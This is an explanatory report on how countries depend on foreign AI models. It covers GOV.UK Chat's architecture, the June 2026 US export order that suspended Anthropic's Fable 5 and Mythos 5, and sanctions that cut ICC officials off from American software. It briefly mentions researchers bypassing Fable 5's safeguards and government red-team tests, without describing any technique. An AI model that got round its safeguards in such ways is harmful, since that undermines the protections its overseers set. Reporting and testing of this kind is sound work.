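# Control over foreign AI models that countries deploy but cannot inspect or host

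## What a country controls when it deploys a foreign AI model

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Governments use such models to answer citizens' questions, translate documents and write software. A model's behaviour comes mainly from its weights, the many billions of numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run it. The company that trains a closed model keeps the weights, so everyone else can only send requests to the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the developer often doesn't release the training data or code.

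Few countries have companies that train leading AI models, so most rent access from a foreign provider, the company that trains the model and controls access to it. The provider is subject to the law of its home state. The deploying country, whose government, public services or main firms rely on the model, controls only some parts of the arrangement. Its local users, the people who use the system or are affected by its output, usually control even less.

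### From a citizen's phone to the weights

When someone in Britain opens the government's app and asks how to apply for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, the question goes to GOV.UK Chat, an assistant built on a closed American model. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), by the Government Digital Service, which runs the assistant, reported more than 15,000 questions in the weeks after the assistant's quiet release in March 2026. Benefits were among the topics in most demand. *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record from October 2025 by the service's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes the pilot version in enough detail to trace a request through the whole system.

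A question to GOV.UK Chat first reaches software that the government wrote, which rejects messages containing phone numbers, email addresses or card numbers. The software then searches an index of about 100,000 official pages and sends the relevant passages to the model. It also sends a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, which tells the model to rely only on official guidance. Another pass through a language model checks the answer for tone, quality and unwanted advice. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that staff have rewritten most of these parts since 2023. Staff can switch the assistant off, and they keep questions and answers for 12 months. The citizen sees an answer, links to its sources and, on *About GOV.UK Chat*, a notice that the service uses the same model as Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The citizen has no way to know if staff change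 the system prompt.

The request then leaves through an API, the interface by which a customer's software calls a model that someone else runs. The provider and the cloud company decide what format the API accepts, and engineers discover changes by reading the documentation or when their code breaks. Small technical choices can increase dependence on the provider. *Use Anthropic SDK for Anthropic models* (2025), a design note, records the team's move from an Amazon interface that covered several providers to Anthropic's own software kit. The team can still change providers. The assistant first ran on the technology behind ChatGPT, as Civil Service World reported, and a minister told Parliament in a written answer of November 2025 that the agreement with Amazon lets the team test models from different suppliers.

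Amazon provides the cloud platform, Bedrock, which runs many companies' models in Amazon's data centres. The pilot called the model through Ireland, but AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says on its *Claude Sonnet 4* page that a request sent that way may run in Ireland, Frankfurt, Stockholm, Milan, Paris or Spain, all outside Britain. Under the terms in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may also suspend a customer's access to any model if the customer breaks the rules or fails to reply to queries emailed to the account's address.

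Who can read the traffic depends on the model. AWS states in a support note that providers cannot enter the accounts where their models run, so Anthropic would ordinarily see neither the question about Universal Credit nor the answer. In June 2026, however, Anthropic released a much stronger model, Claude Fable 5, on Bedrock on condition that customers let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, with human review. Security teams got no advance notice, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS has since changed the terms and now keeps that model's traffic itself for up to 30 days. Its staff may review flagged items, but it does not pass them to Anthropic. Customers could read both sets of terms, but citizens would have heard of them only from the ministry.

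OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" in which business customers and users can override the provider's defaults but not its hard rules. A provider writes the system prompt for its own chat products. A ministry using the API writes its own system prompt, but the provider's hard rules still take priority over it.

Providers also run safety filters, separate programs that can block a request regardless of how the model would have answered. In *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic explains that a block on its newer models arrives as a normal response carrying a refusal code, usually with a category such as cyber or biology. The ministry's engineers can see that code, and the ministry decides what to show the citizen. On Anthropic's own API, a customer can ask for a second model to answer blocked requests. The response names that model, but by default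 Anthropic picks it and does not publish the routing for each model. One blocked category covers requests that could help develop competing AI models, and harmless machine-learning work can trigger it, which is a problem for a country hoping to use a rented model to build its own. Anthropic can also change what a filter blocks while a model is in service. *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* announces one such change.

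Only the provider can retrain or replace the model's weights, and the British team wrote that it must "constantly monitor for updates or changes" that could affect its service. Its tools include test questions with ideal answers and automated checks on live traffic. The model version in DSIT's record was retired, meaning permanently shut down, on 14 October 2026, and AWS now returns an error to anyone who calls it. A silent update, which is an unannounced change in a served model's behaviour, would produce no error, so engineers would have to catch it by testing. Citizens would see only somewhat different answers.

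### Hosting a model and inspecting it

A government can host a foreign AI model, or run it on its own machines, without being able to inspect it, or find out why it behaves as it does. People tend to confuse hosting with inspecting in political arguments about foreign AI.

A government can inspect a foreign AI model without hosting it. In March 2026, a minister told Parliament that the AI Security Institute, a British state body, had helped to attack GOV.UK Chat in controlled tests before its wider release. Those tests did not require the model's weights. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, put more than 22,000 artificial citizen questions to leading models and compared the replies with official guidance. Tests like these show what a model does but only hint at why. Deeper access reveals more. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and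 American assessment in which testers ran closed models with the outer safeguards switched off. Comparing those results with the ordinary service's would show which refusals come from a filter and which come from the weights. An ordinary ministry cannot switch off these safeguards itself, so how far it can inspect a closed model depends largely on what the provider allows.

A country can also host a model it cannot inspect. A ministry can run an open-weight model in data centres inside the country, which is called national hosting, whoever owns the weights. No foreign provider can then switch off the ministry's copy by closing an API. But the weights are still billions of unlabelled numbers, often with no record of the training data. One of the wrong answers in the Open Data Institute's tests came from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model that anyone can host.

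Storing data at home gives a country even less control. Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI* that a law can keep data inside a country while foreign companies still access and manage it. They add that a government may start with its own model and gradually lose control of it through updates, further training on user feedback and links to outside services. To prevent that, a country needs people who can audit the model year after year, as well as a data centre.

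### How many countries are in this position

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps a Sovereign AI Index of government-backed projects to build national AI capacity outside the United States and China. Its paper *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, updated in August 2026, places 90 per cent of the computing power needed to develop and run frontier AI in those two countries. Their companies made virtually all of the top-ranked models. The computing figure uses data from June 2025, which is old for an industry building this quickly. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

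CNAS counts 185 national projects. More than three-fifths have at least one disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so American firms are involved in about half of all projects. But the share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between April and August 2026.

These figures probably understate the dependence, because the index tracks attempts to escape it and omits ministries that rent a model through an API. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026), for example, lists Britain among the few places with working national programmes in computing, models and data, yet GOV.UK Chat runs on an American model. The word "partner" also covers very different relationships. A customer can keep using installed chips after the chip maker stops selling, but loses access to a model when the provider closes its API.

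### Hubs, chokepoints and degrees of sovereignty

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how this kind of concentration turns into power in banking and the internet. It starts from the finding that large networks tend to grow a few hubs with far more connections than the rest. A state with legal authority over a hub can make it hand over information about others, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. The state needs laws and agencies through which to give these orders, even if the hub is on its territory. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could do both, provided they agreed. In internet communications, the United States could collect information by itself but lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other countries be cut off.

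Rented AI fits this account closely. Providers and cloud platforms are the hubs. A home state might demand stored prompts, a worry that a security researcher quoted by InfoQ raised for European customers of American providers. The power to cut countries off, which was missing in the internet case, comes from export control. This is a home state's legal power to require a licence before technology reaches foreign persons or places. The United States used export control on two Anthropic models in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski concluded from that order that access to the best models is a privilege the producing state can withdraw within days, even from allies.

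Farrell and Newman were arguing against scholars who expected several hubs to emerge and dependence to run both ways. There is some evidence for that view in AI. According to Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, in late 2024, and for roughly 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. A country therefore has some choice about whom to depend on, but a ministry renting a model has little leverage over its supplier beyond taking its business elsewhere. Its country may hold a chokepoint in some other trade, a possibility that Farrell and Newman took up in a later essay, *The Weaponized World Economy*.

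Complete independence is out of reach for nearly everyone, so researchers increasingly treat AI sovereignty as a quantity. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, define it as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI. They propose two ratios between 0 and 1: the share of the country's AI computing power that comes from its own sources, and the equivalent share of its frontier models. Singh and Sengupta use four parts, namely data (D), computing (C), control over models (M) and the fit with local languages and values (N). Each runs from 0 to 1, and their index is a weighted sum:

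S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N, where the weights w add up to 1.

In this mathematical model, a government sets the weights according to its priorities. Control over AI models also grows with the product of data and computing capacity, so spending on data centres adds little control in a country with poor data.

The index is useful for planning a budget, but it is misleading about what happens if a foreign provider cuts off access. A country that weights the four components equally and scores 0.9 on data, 0.7 on computing, 0.6 on values and 0.1 on models has an index of 0.575, which seems respectable. But if its benefits assistant depends on a foreign provider's model weights, the assistant stops working on the day the provider withdraws them. A service fails if any essential part fails, and an average does not show this. Woodward and Rogoyski give a more practical account. They separate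 what most states can control (running models, deploying them, data and governance) from what they cannot, which is training frontier models at the leaders' pace.

### Four claims to control

The provider trained the model, so it is best placed to know how the model fails. It also serves every customer at once, and a rule against helping with weapons does little good if any one customer can turn it off.

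The home state has the legal power to stop the provider before a dangerous capability spreads. According to a Lawfare article, a model with strong hacking abilities could give hostile actors a real advantage against banks and infrastructure if its guardrails failed. But export controls probably don't achieve much, according to the same article, since China narrowed the gap during three years of chip restrictions.

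The deploying government answers to its public when the service fails. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, grants that governments have sound reasons to want a say over technology used within their borders, including national security and resilient supply. This concession is more significant because he is a former acting US commerce secretary.

Local users bear the consequences of a deployed model, whoever trained it. A claimant who gets a wrong answer about a benefit, for example, may lose money. OpenAI itself writes that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, and to be able to question it. Users' claim to this is separate from any claim their government makes. A national ministry can impose values on a minority as easily as a foreign company can. Singh and Sengupta ask whose values a "sovereign" system would carry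 in a country as varied as India, and with what democratic legitimacy.

### Five questions for every case

1. Can someone outside the country end access? The answer should name who can do it, by what legal or technical means, and with how much notice.

2. Can someone outside change how the system behaves while it keeps running? New weights, a stricter filter and a revised system prompt can all do this, and different people control each of them.

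3. Is the change visible, and to whom? An error message reaches engineers, and a published notice reaches those who read it. Citizens may have nothing to go on except the answers.

4. Whose values does the system follow? Official guidance can supply the facts in an answer about benefits while the provider still decides what the model refuses and how it treats a disputed subject. Changing those choices, by training or by standing instructions, is value tuning. Provider, home state and deploying government may each try it.

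5. What recourse exists, and for whom? A government may have a contract, a court or a diplomatic channel. A citizen often has less. In the part of the GOV.UK Chat record reserved for appeals, DSIT wrote that the tool makes no decisions and only summarises guidance, which leaves a misinformed claimant to check the linked page.

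## The June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American export order of June 2026 barred foreigners from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one system that Anthropic had just released. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters against requests that could help a hacker. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic supplied it only to Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use such models to find and repair flaws in their own software. Within hours of the government's letter, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, including Americans.

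### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting AI companies to show their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer's legal briefing *License to model* (2026) notes that the order expressly created no licensing requirement. The scheme was voluntary, but Anthropic had given officials an early look at its models. Amazon researchers then reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government treated the report as a national security matter. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export control when that failed.

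The Commerce Department's letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, close to midnight in Paris and Berlin. From then on Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person anywhere access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. According to HSF Kramer, the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

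Anthropic shut both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A billing address is only weak evidence of a user's nationality, and one company account can serve employees from a dozen countries.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), that allowed certain "trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5. It did not cover Fable 5. Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) that the approved group comprised more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. Fable 5 had been out for three days before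 the shutdown, which lasted almost 19 days.

### An export in which nothing leaves the country

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the American export rules, the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". This rule is why the letter could apply to a French engineer working in San Francisco.

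A new export rule usually takes time because the government first publishes a proposal and invites comments. BIS can avoid this wait by sending an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement applies at once, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The government doesn't publish these letters. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS usually uses them to stop American makers of chips and chip-making equipment from supplying specific customers, mostly in China, who may be involved in weapons work. Nvidia received one in 2025. The Anthropic letter instead applied to everyone who was not an American citizen or permanent resident.

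Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, in the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. The firm grants that the worry about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. But it says that using these powers against every foreign person, regardless of country, is unprecedented.

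The reading of "export" was the bigger stretch. When someone in Lisbon queries a model hosted in the United States, only text crosses the border. BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote use under export control. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Commerce did not already have this power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislatures also pass laws to settle doubts.

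Rozenshtein, a law professor, asks what the government was controlling. The law most clearly covers model weights, but customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly have locked out Anthropic's foreign researchers, including people the company might need to fix the problem. Dangerous output, such as working attack code, arguably counts as "technology" under the broad definition in the regulations. That would justify blocking attack code, but not harmless output such as recipes or translations. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce had to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

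Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued the government in June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's legal powers. Anthropic chose to negotiate instead. Legion's suit might have settled whether answering a foreigner's question is an export, but Commerce lifted the controls about a week after it was filed, apparently before any judge had ruled.

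### The rule on weights that Washington never enforced

The government had already written a more orderly rule for advanced models. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, the first American export control on model weights. It applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. The framework also sorted countries into three tiers, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Eighteen close allies had preferential access, arms-embargoed countries faced a near-total ban, and all other countries faced caps on imported computing power. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes an exception that let companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries export closed weights to anywhere not under an arms embargo.

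The rule put some allies in the middle tier, and they criticised it strongly. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it, saying it would have stifled innovation. The text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed it, though accounts of the episode often treat the rule as gone from May 2025. So on the evening of 12 June 2026 the United States still had a published rule about advanced models, with a threshold and an exception for allies, which it had promised not to apply.

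The abandoned rule would have been much more predictable and less restrictive for a deploying country than the letter. Its threshold and list of allies were public. Because it controlled copies of the weights, a ministry in a middle-tier country could have kept sending requests to a model in an American data centre. The letter had no published criteria and no exception for allies, and it covered those requests as well as any transfer of the model between or within foreign countries.

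### Who lost access abroad

Fable 5 became unavailable on Anthropic's apps and API and on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Mythos 5 had far fewer users, but some of them ran essential services. The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026) cites a company statement that Anthropic had given Mythos to selected organisations in more than 15 countries so that they could scan their systems for weaknesses. These included organisations in health care, communications, power and water. Anthropic offered the European Union access in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

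Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running. An assistant built on an older Claude model, as the GOV.UK Chat pilot was, would have kept working. Few public services can have depended on a model that was three days old.

Early adopters could have been using Fable 5 without anyone having decided to, because some software automatically switches to a provider's newest model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, singles out such software and tells them to look for hidden calls to the model in sales tools, coding environments and automated agents. It also warns that moving to Opus 4.8 might require a fresh review of data rules, promises to customers and validation procedures, which is slow in a bank or a ministry.

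Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the shutdown's losses, whether in money, working hours or systems left unrepaired. Legion, a litigant, alleged that losing access significantly harmed its Canadian teams' work. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses that had built the models into their work stopped mid-task, and that customers in allied countries usually had no contractual remedy. They add that ordinary continuity plans had not allowed for a provider being able to run a service but legally forbidden to do so.

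The economic damage was probably modest, since customers had used the models for only three days and had decent substitutes. The harm to security is harder to estimate. A foreign water company that was scanning its network with Mythos 5 lost the tool for weeks, and any flaw it would have found in that time stayed open.

### Europe's reaction and the G7 summit

European politicians were calling the order a "kill switch" within hours. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, collects reactions from French politicians who agree on little else. Jordan Bardella, on the right, urged support for Mistral, France's best-known AI company, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier was milder, accepting that powerful models might need restrictions but objecting to any that discriminate against partners. Bertuzzi, in *AI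 takes centre stage at G7*, quotes him as saying, "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe."

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. French President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of such models, but described their response as "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. He also said nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be switched off at any moment, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026). He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

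Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was more conciliatory. She praised American moves to make AI companies release powerful models responsibly, and said both sides would gain if Europeans could use the best ones. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that she added that the EU was becoming a leading market for industrial AI, perhaps to remind the Americans present that Europeans were their customers.

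Leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, but their joint statement only asked officials to study how such models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea joined some of the discussions as guests, but most countries that rent American models took no part.

Some companies saw an opportunity. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, told the gathering that the G7 should aim to produce both the most capable AI and the second most capable, so that China would not hold second place. Cohere would presumably benefit if governments adopted that goal.

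### What came back on 1 July

Fable 5 returned with a new filter that Anthropic had worked on with the US government. The filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. A programmer in Nairobi therefore regained access to Fable 5 but was switched to the weaker model more often, because of an agreement between an American company and the US government.

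Some customers waited longer than others. Anthropic gave a date for restoring access on its own platforms, but promised only to move as quickly as possible on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's. Foreign members of Project Glasswing had no date either. Chatham House noted on 2 July that all the organisations approved on 26 June were American, and that Anthropic was still working with the government on access for international partners.

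Washington lifted the controls in return for promises from Anthropic. Lutnick's letter lifting them, which Sobhan summarises in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), cited the company's agreement to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic fell short. Anthropic's own announcement went further, offering government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards, with help from company engineers and computing power. The company also promised to share its threat reports with officials before publishing them. Lutnick wrote on X that two weeks of joint work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

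Foreign customers and their governments had no part in these commitments. Anthropic did not promise to warn them of another order, hear their objections or let them test the new filter before it went live. Foreign testers could have contributed, since Britain's AI Security Institute had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

During the shutdown, Anthropic amended its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes the change was meant to help it comply with the order. American users lost the models in June too, which probably gave Washington a domestic reason to settle quickly. A provider that can sort its users by nationality could cut off only foreigners next time, and Washington might then have less reason to settle quickly.

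### The case for the order and the case against it

The government argued that Anthropic had refused to withdraw a dangerous product. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a bypass serious enough to enable the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or take the model down, and the government reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort. Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

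The official who spoke to Axios also said the models had to stay locked down until the American national security apparatus had strengthened its defenses, perhaps within a few weeks. Allied agencies faced the same threat and needed the same time to strengthen theirs, but the order took away the best tool for doing so.

Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure, saying that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass and that other public models could find the same flaws. It argued that applying such a standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. In Anthropic's later tests, every model it tried, including several older ones, could reproduce the only attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. Anthropic had a stake in the result, but others shared its doubts. More than 80 security executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according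 to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later thought the document that had raised the alarm was misleading.

Anthropic agreed that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and technically grounded. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power only days before the letter arrived. The company was also fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting, which led some observers to suspect a grudge.

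Even if the danger was as great as Sacks said, nationality was a poor basis for restricting access. Christakis points out that the order denied the models to a French or British expert defending a power grid but did not cover an American criminal. *Mythos danger false alarm*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, calls the ban irrelevant, partly because so much commercial software already has flaws that hackers can exploit.

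### Why Commerce reached for export control

Officials most likely wanted the models gone that evening and had no other law that worked fast enough. Reiners' *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (2026), also from CEPA, describes the shutoff as a knee-jerk response with the only tool available. Christakis reaches a similar view by examining the alternatives. The president can use emergency economic powers only after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and an exemption for informational materials might protect a service that generates text. The Defense Production Act mainly lets the government direct what companies produce, which is very different from ordering a recall. No American agency can recall an AI model as the Food and Drug Administration can act against a drug.

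Export controls could take effect at once, but they apply only to foreigners. Officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans. If so, they were not trying to single out Europe. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, fables, and hard truths about AI governance* attributes the improvisation to the lack of a comprehensive federal AI law.

This account fits the first fortnight well but later events less well. By 26 June officials could choose which organisations regained access, and they chose American ones. They also exempted those organisations' foreign employees, so Commerce could evidently make exceptions for foreigners. The list included no hospitals or water companies in allied countries, though it could have.

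The June order cut Europeans off from the models, although Reiners describes it as a hasty reaction with no hostile purpose towards Europe. He thinks European fears of a kill switch are overblown, because a White House that wanted to coerce its allies has less self-destructive ways to do it than shutting off its own companies' products. That is a good argument against expecting deliberate coercion, but a government planning for continuity also has to allow for mistakes in Washington. Another CEPA article stresses that the Europeans had no warning and no transition period.

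The United States takes this risk seriously when it is the customer. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* contrasts the order, which forced Anthropic to cut off allied governments, with a memo insisting that no vendor should be able to cut the American government off from a model important to its security. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries may now turn to Chinese AI. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), experts argue that improvised decisions about access are undermining Washington's campaign to sell American AI abroad.

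The order is good evidence that the United States can revoke access, even from allies or by accident. It is weaker evidence that the government would shut down a model that had been in wide use for a year, because American hospitals and banks would by then depend on it too, and the pressure to leave it running would be far greater.

### American limits on access since June

In late June, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request, without an export order. It released them only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not quite the best process. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary such cooperation can be when the alternative is sudden export controls. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve customers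 for their most advanced systems. A foreign company denied access this way may not learn who excluded it, and it has no published decision to challenge.

In October Reiners wrote that American controls on frontier models had "only tightened" since the G7 summit, but the Reuters story he links in support predates the summit and covers the June order, which Commerce had lifted by October. Informal restrictions do exist, but their scope is hard to establish because companies and officials agree on them in private. The EU had asked Washington to guarantee future access and received no assurance, even an informal one.

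The main formal change was a rule on computing power that took effect on 19 November. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, or to companies from other arms-embargoed countries or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants to stop companies from getting round chip controls by renting the chips remotely. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. Although the rule was already in force, BIS published the text and invited comments for 60 days, whereas nobody had a chance to comment on the letter to Anthropic.

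The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for buyers with an American parent company if the exporter reports the sale. Under the rule, a Brazilian ministry can still send requests to a model in the United States. But a Brazilian company now needs a licence for the chips to build an AI data centre in Brazil, while an American cloud company building one there does not.

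## Sanctions that cut off software: the International Criminal Court and Nayara Energy

The June 2026 order controlled a technology, whereas sanctions target people and organisations. A government adds a name to a list, and companies subject to its law must stop doing business with whoever is on it. In 2025 an American listing and a European one each took effect partly through Microsoft, which supplied the targets' email. Both cases involved email and cloud software rather than AI models, but sanctions law also binds companies that sell access to models.

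### The prosecutor's mailbox

The International Criminal Court (ICC), in The Hague, prosecutes war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States isn't a member and rejects the court's authority over Americans. On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14203. According to *Defending Justice* (2025), a legal brief by the Palestinian human rights group Al-Haq, the order threatens sanctions against anyone who helps the court investigate the United States or its allies. The first target was the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan.

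By May, Khan had lost access to his email and bank accounts, according to Africanews' *US sanctions on ICC prosecutor cripple tribunal's work* (2025). Court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service, according to a passage quoted in Belshaw's *The International Criminal Court’s chief prosecutor has lost access to his email*.

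Microsoft disputes this. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company's measures had "in no way included the termination of services to the ICC", according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Microsoft also said the court itself moved Khan's email to Proton, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor*. A Microsoft executive later told a British parliamentary committee that the court and "not Microsoft" had made the decision. The company then asked Parliament to correct his evidence, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

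Both accounts could be largely true. Microsoft could have kept serving the court even though Khan lost his email. If Microsoft told the court that it could no longer host his account because of the sanctions, and the court then closed the account, each could say the other had made the decision.

### What the judges lost

The United States sanctioned four ICC judges in June 2025. On 20 August it added two more judges and two deputy prosecutors, whom JURIST's *Netherlands dispatch* (2025) names. Because of the sanctions, Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal closed the accounts of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, and Expedia cancelled his bookings. He compared his situation to living in the 1990s, before the internet, according to heise online's *How a French judge was digitally cut off by the USA*.

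Another judge, Hohler, lost her Apple ID and iCloud account. "These cancellations happened overnight without advance warning," she said in remarks JusticeInfo published. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost her credit cards, whichever country had issued them. Amazon and Google cancelled her accounts, and she worried constantly that others would follow, according to *Credit cards cancelled, Google accounts closed*.

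The court also relied on American companies for its casework. JusticeInfo reports that in 2022 the court signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract with Relativity, a Chicago company that works with Microsoft, for a cloud platform on which prosecutors store and analyse evidence. If that platform closed, the witnesses and victims whose evidence is on it might be the worst affected. Within three weeks of the executive order, Thorne (2025) had raised its possible effects on the court's use of AI and digital evidence in *Artificial Sanctions*.

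### Leaving Microsoft before the deadline

In autumn 2025 the court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German package. Osvaldo Zavala Giler, the official responsible for the court's IT, said it had to reduce its dependence "even if this is expensive, inefficient and inconvenient in the short term", according to Brussels Signal (2025). ANP's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that by late September 2026 the court had switched, paid staff months in advance, and found emergency arrangements for banking and health insurance. Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026) reported instead that Microsoft had ended the relationship because of American restrictions. ANP's version fits better with the plans the court had announced a year earlier.

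On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the court itself. The measures cut it off from American technology companies, financial services and the dollar, and gave American firms six months to end their business with it (Quell, 2026, *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court*). Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the court had no jurisdiction over Americans and that both main American parties had deep reservations about it. He also demanded that the court end its threats "or we will end the ICC" (Lee, 2026, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*). The court called the sanctions an attempt to obstruct justice. Eight governments, including those of Britain, Germany and Japan, objected jointly.

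The institution therefore had half a year to prepare, while its judges had lost personal accounts overnight.

### Nayara Energy and the law of a third place

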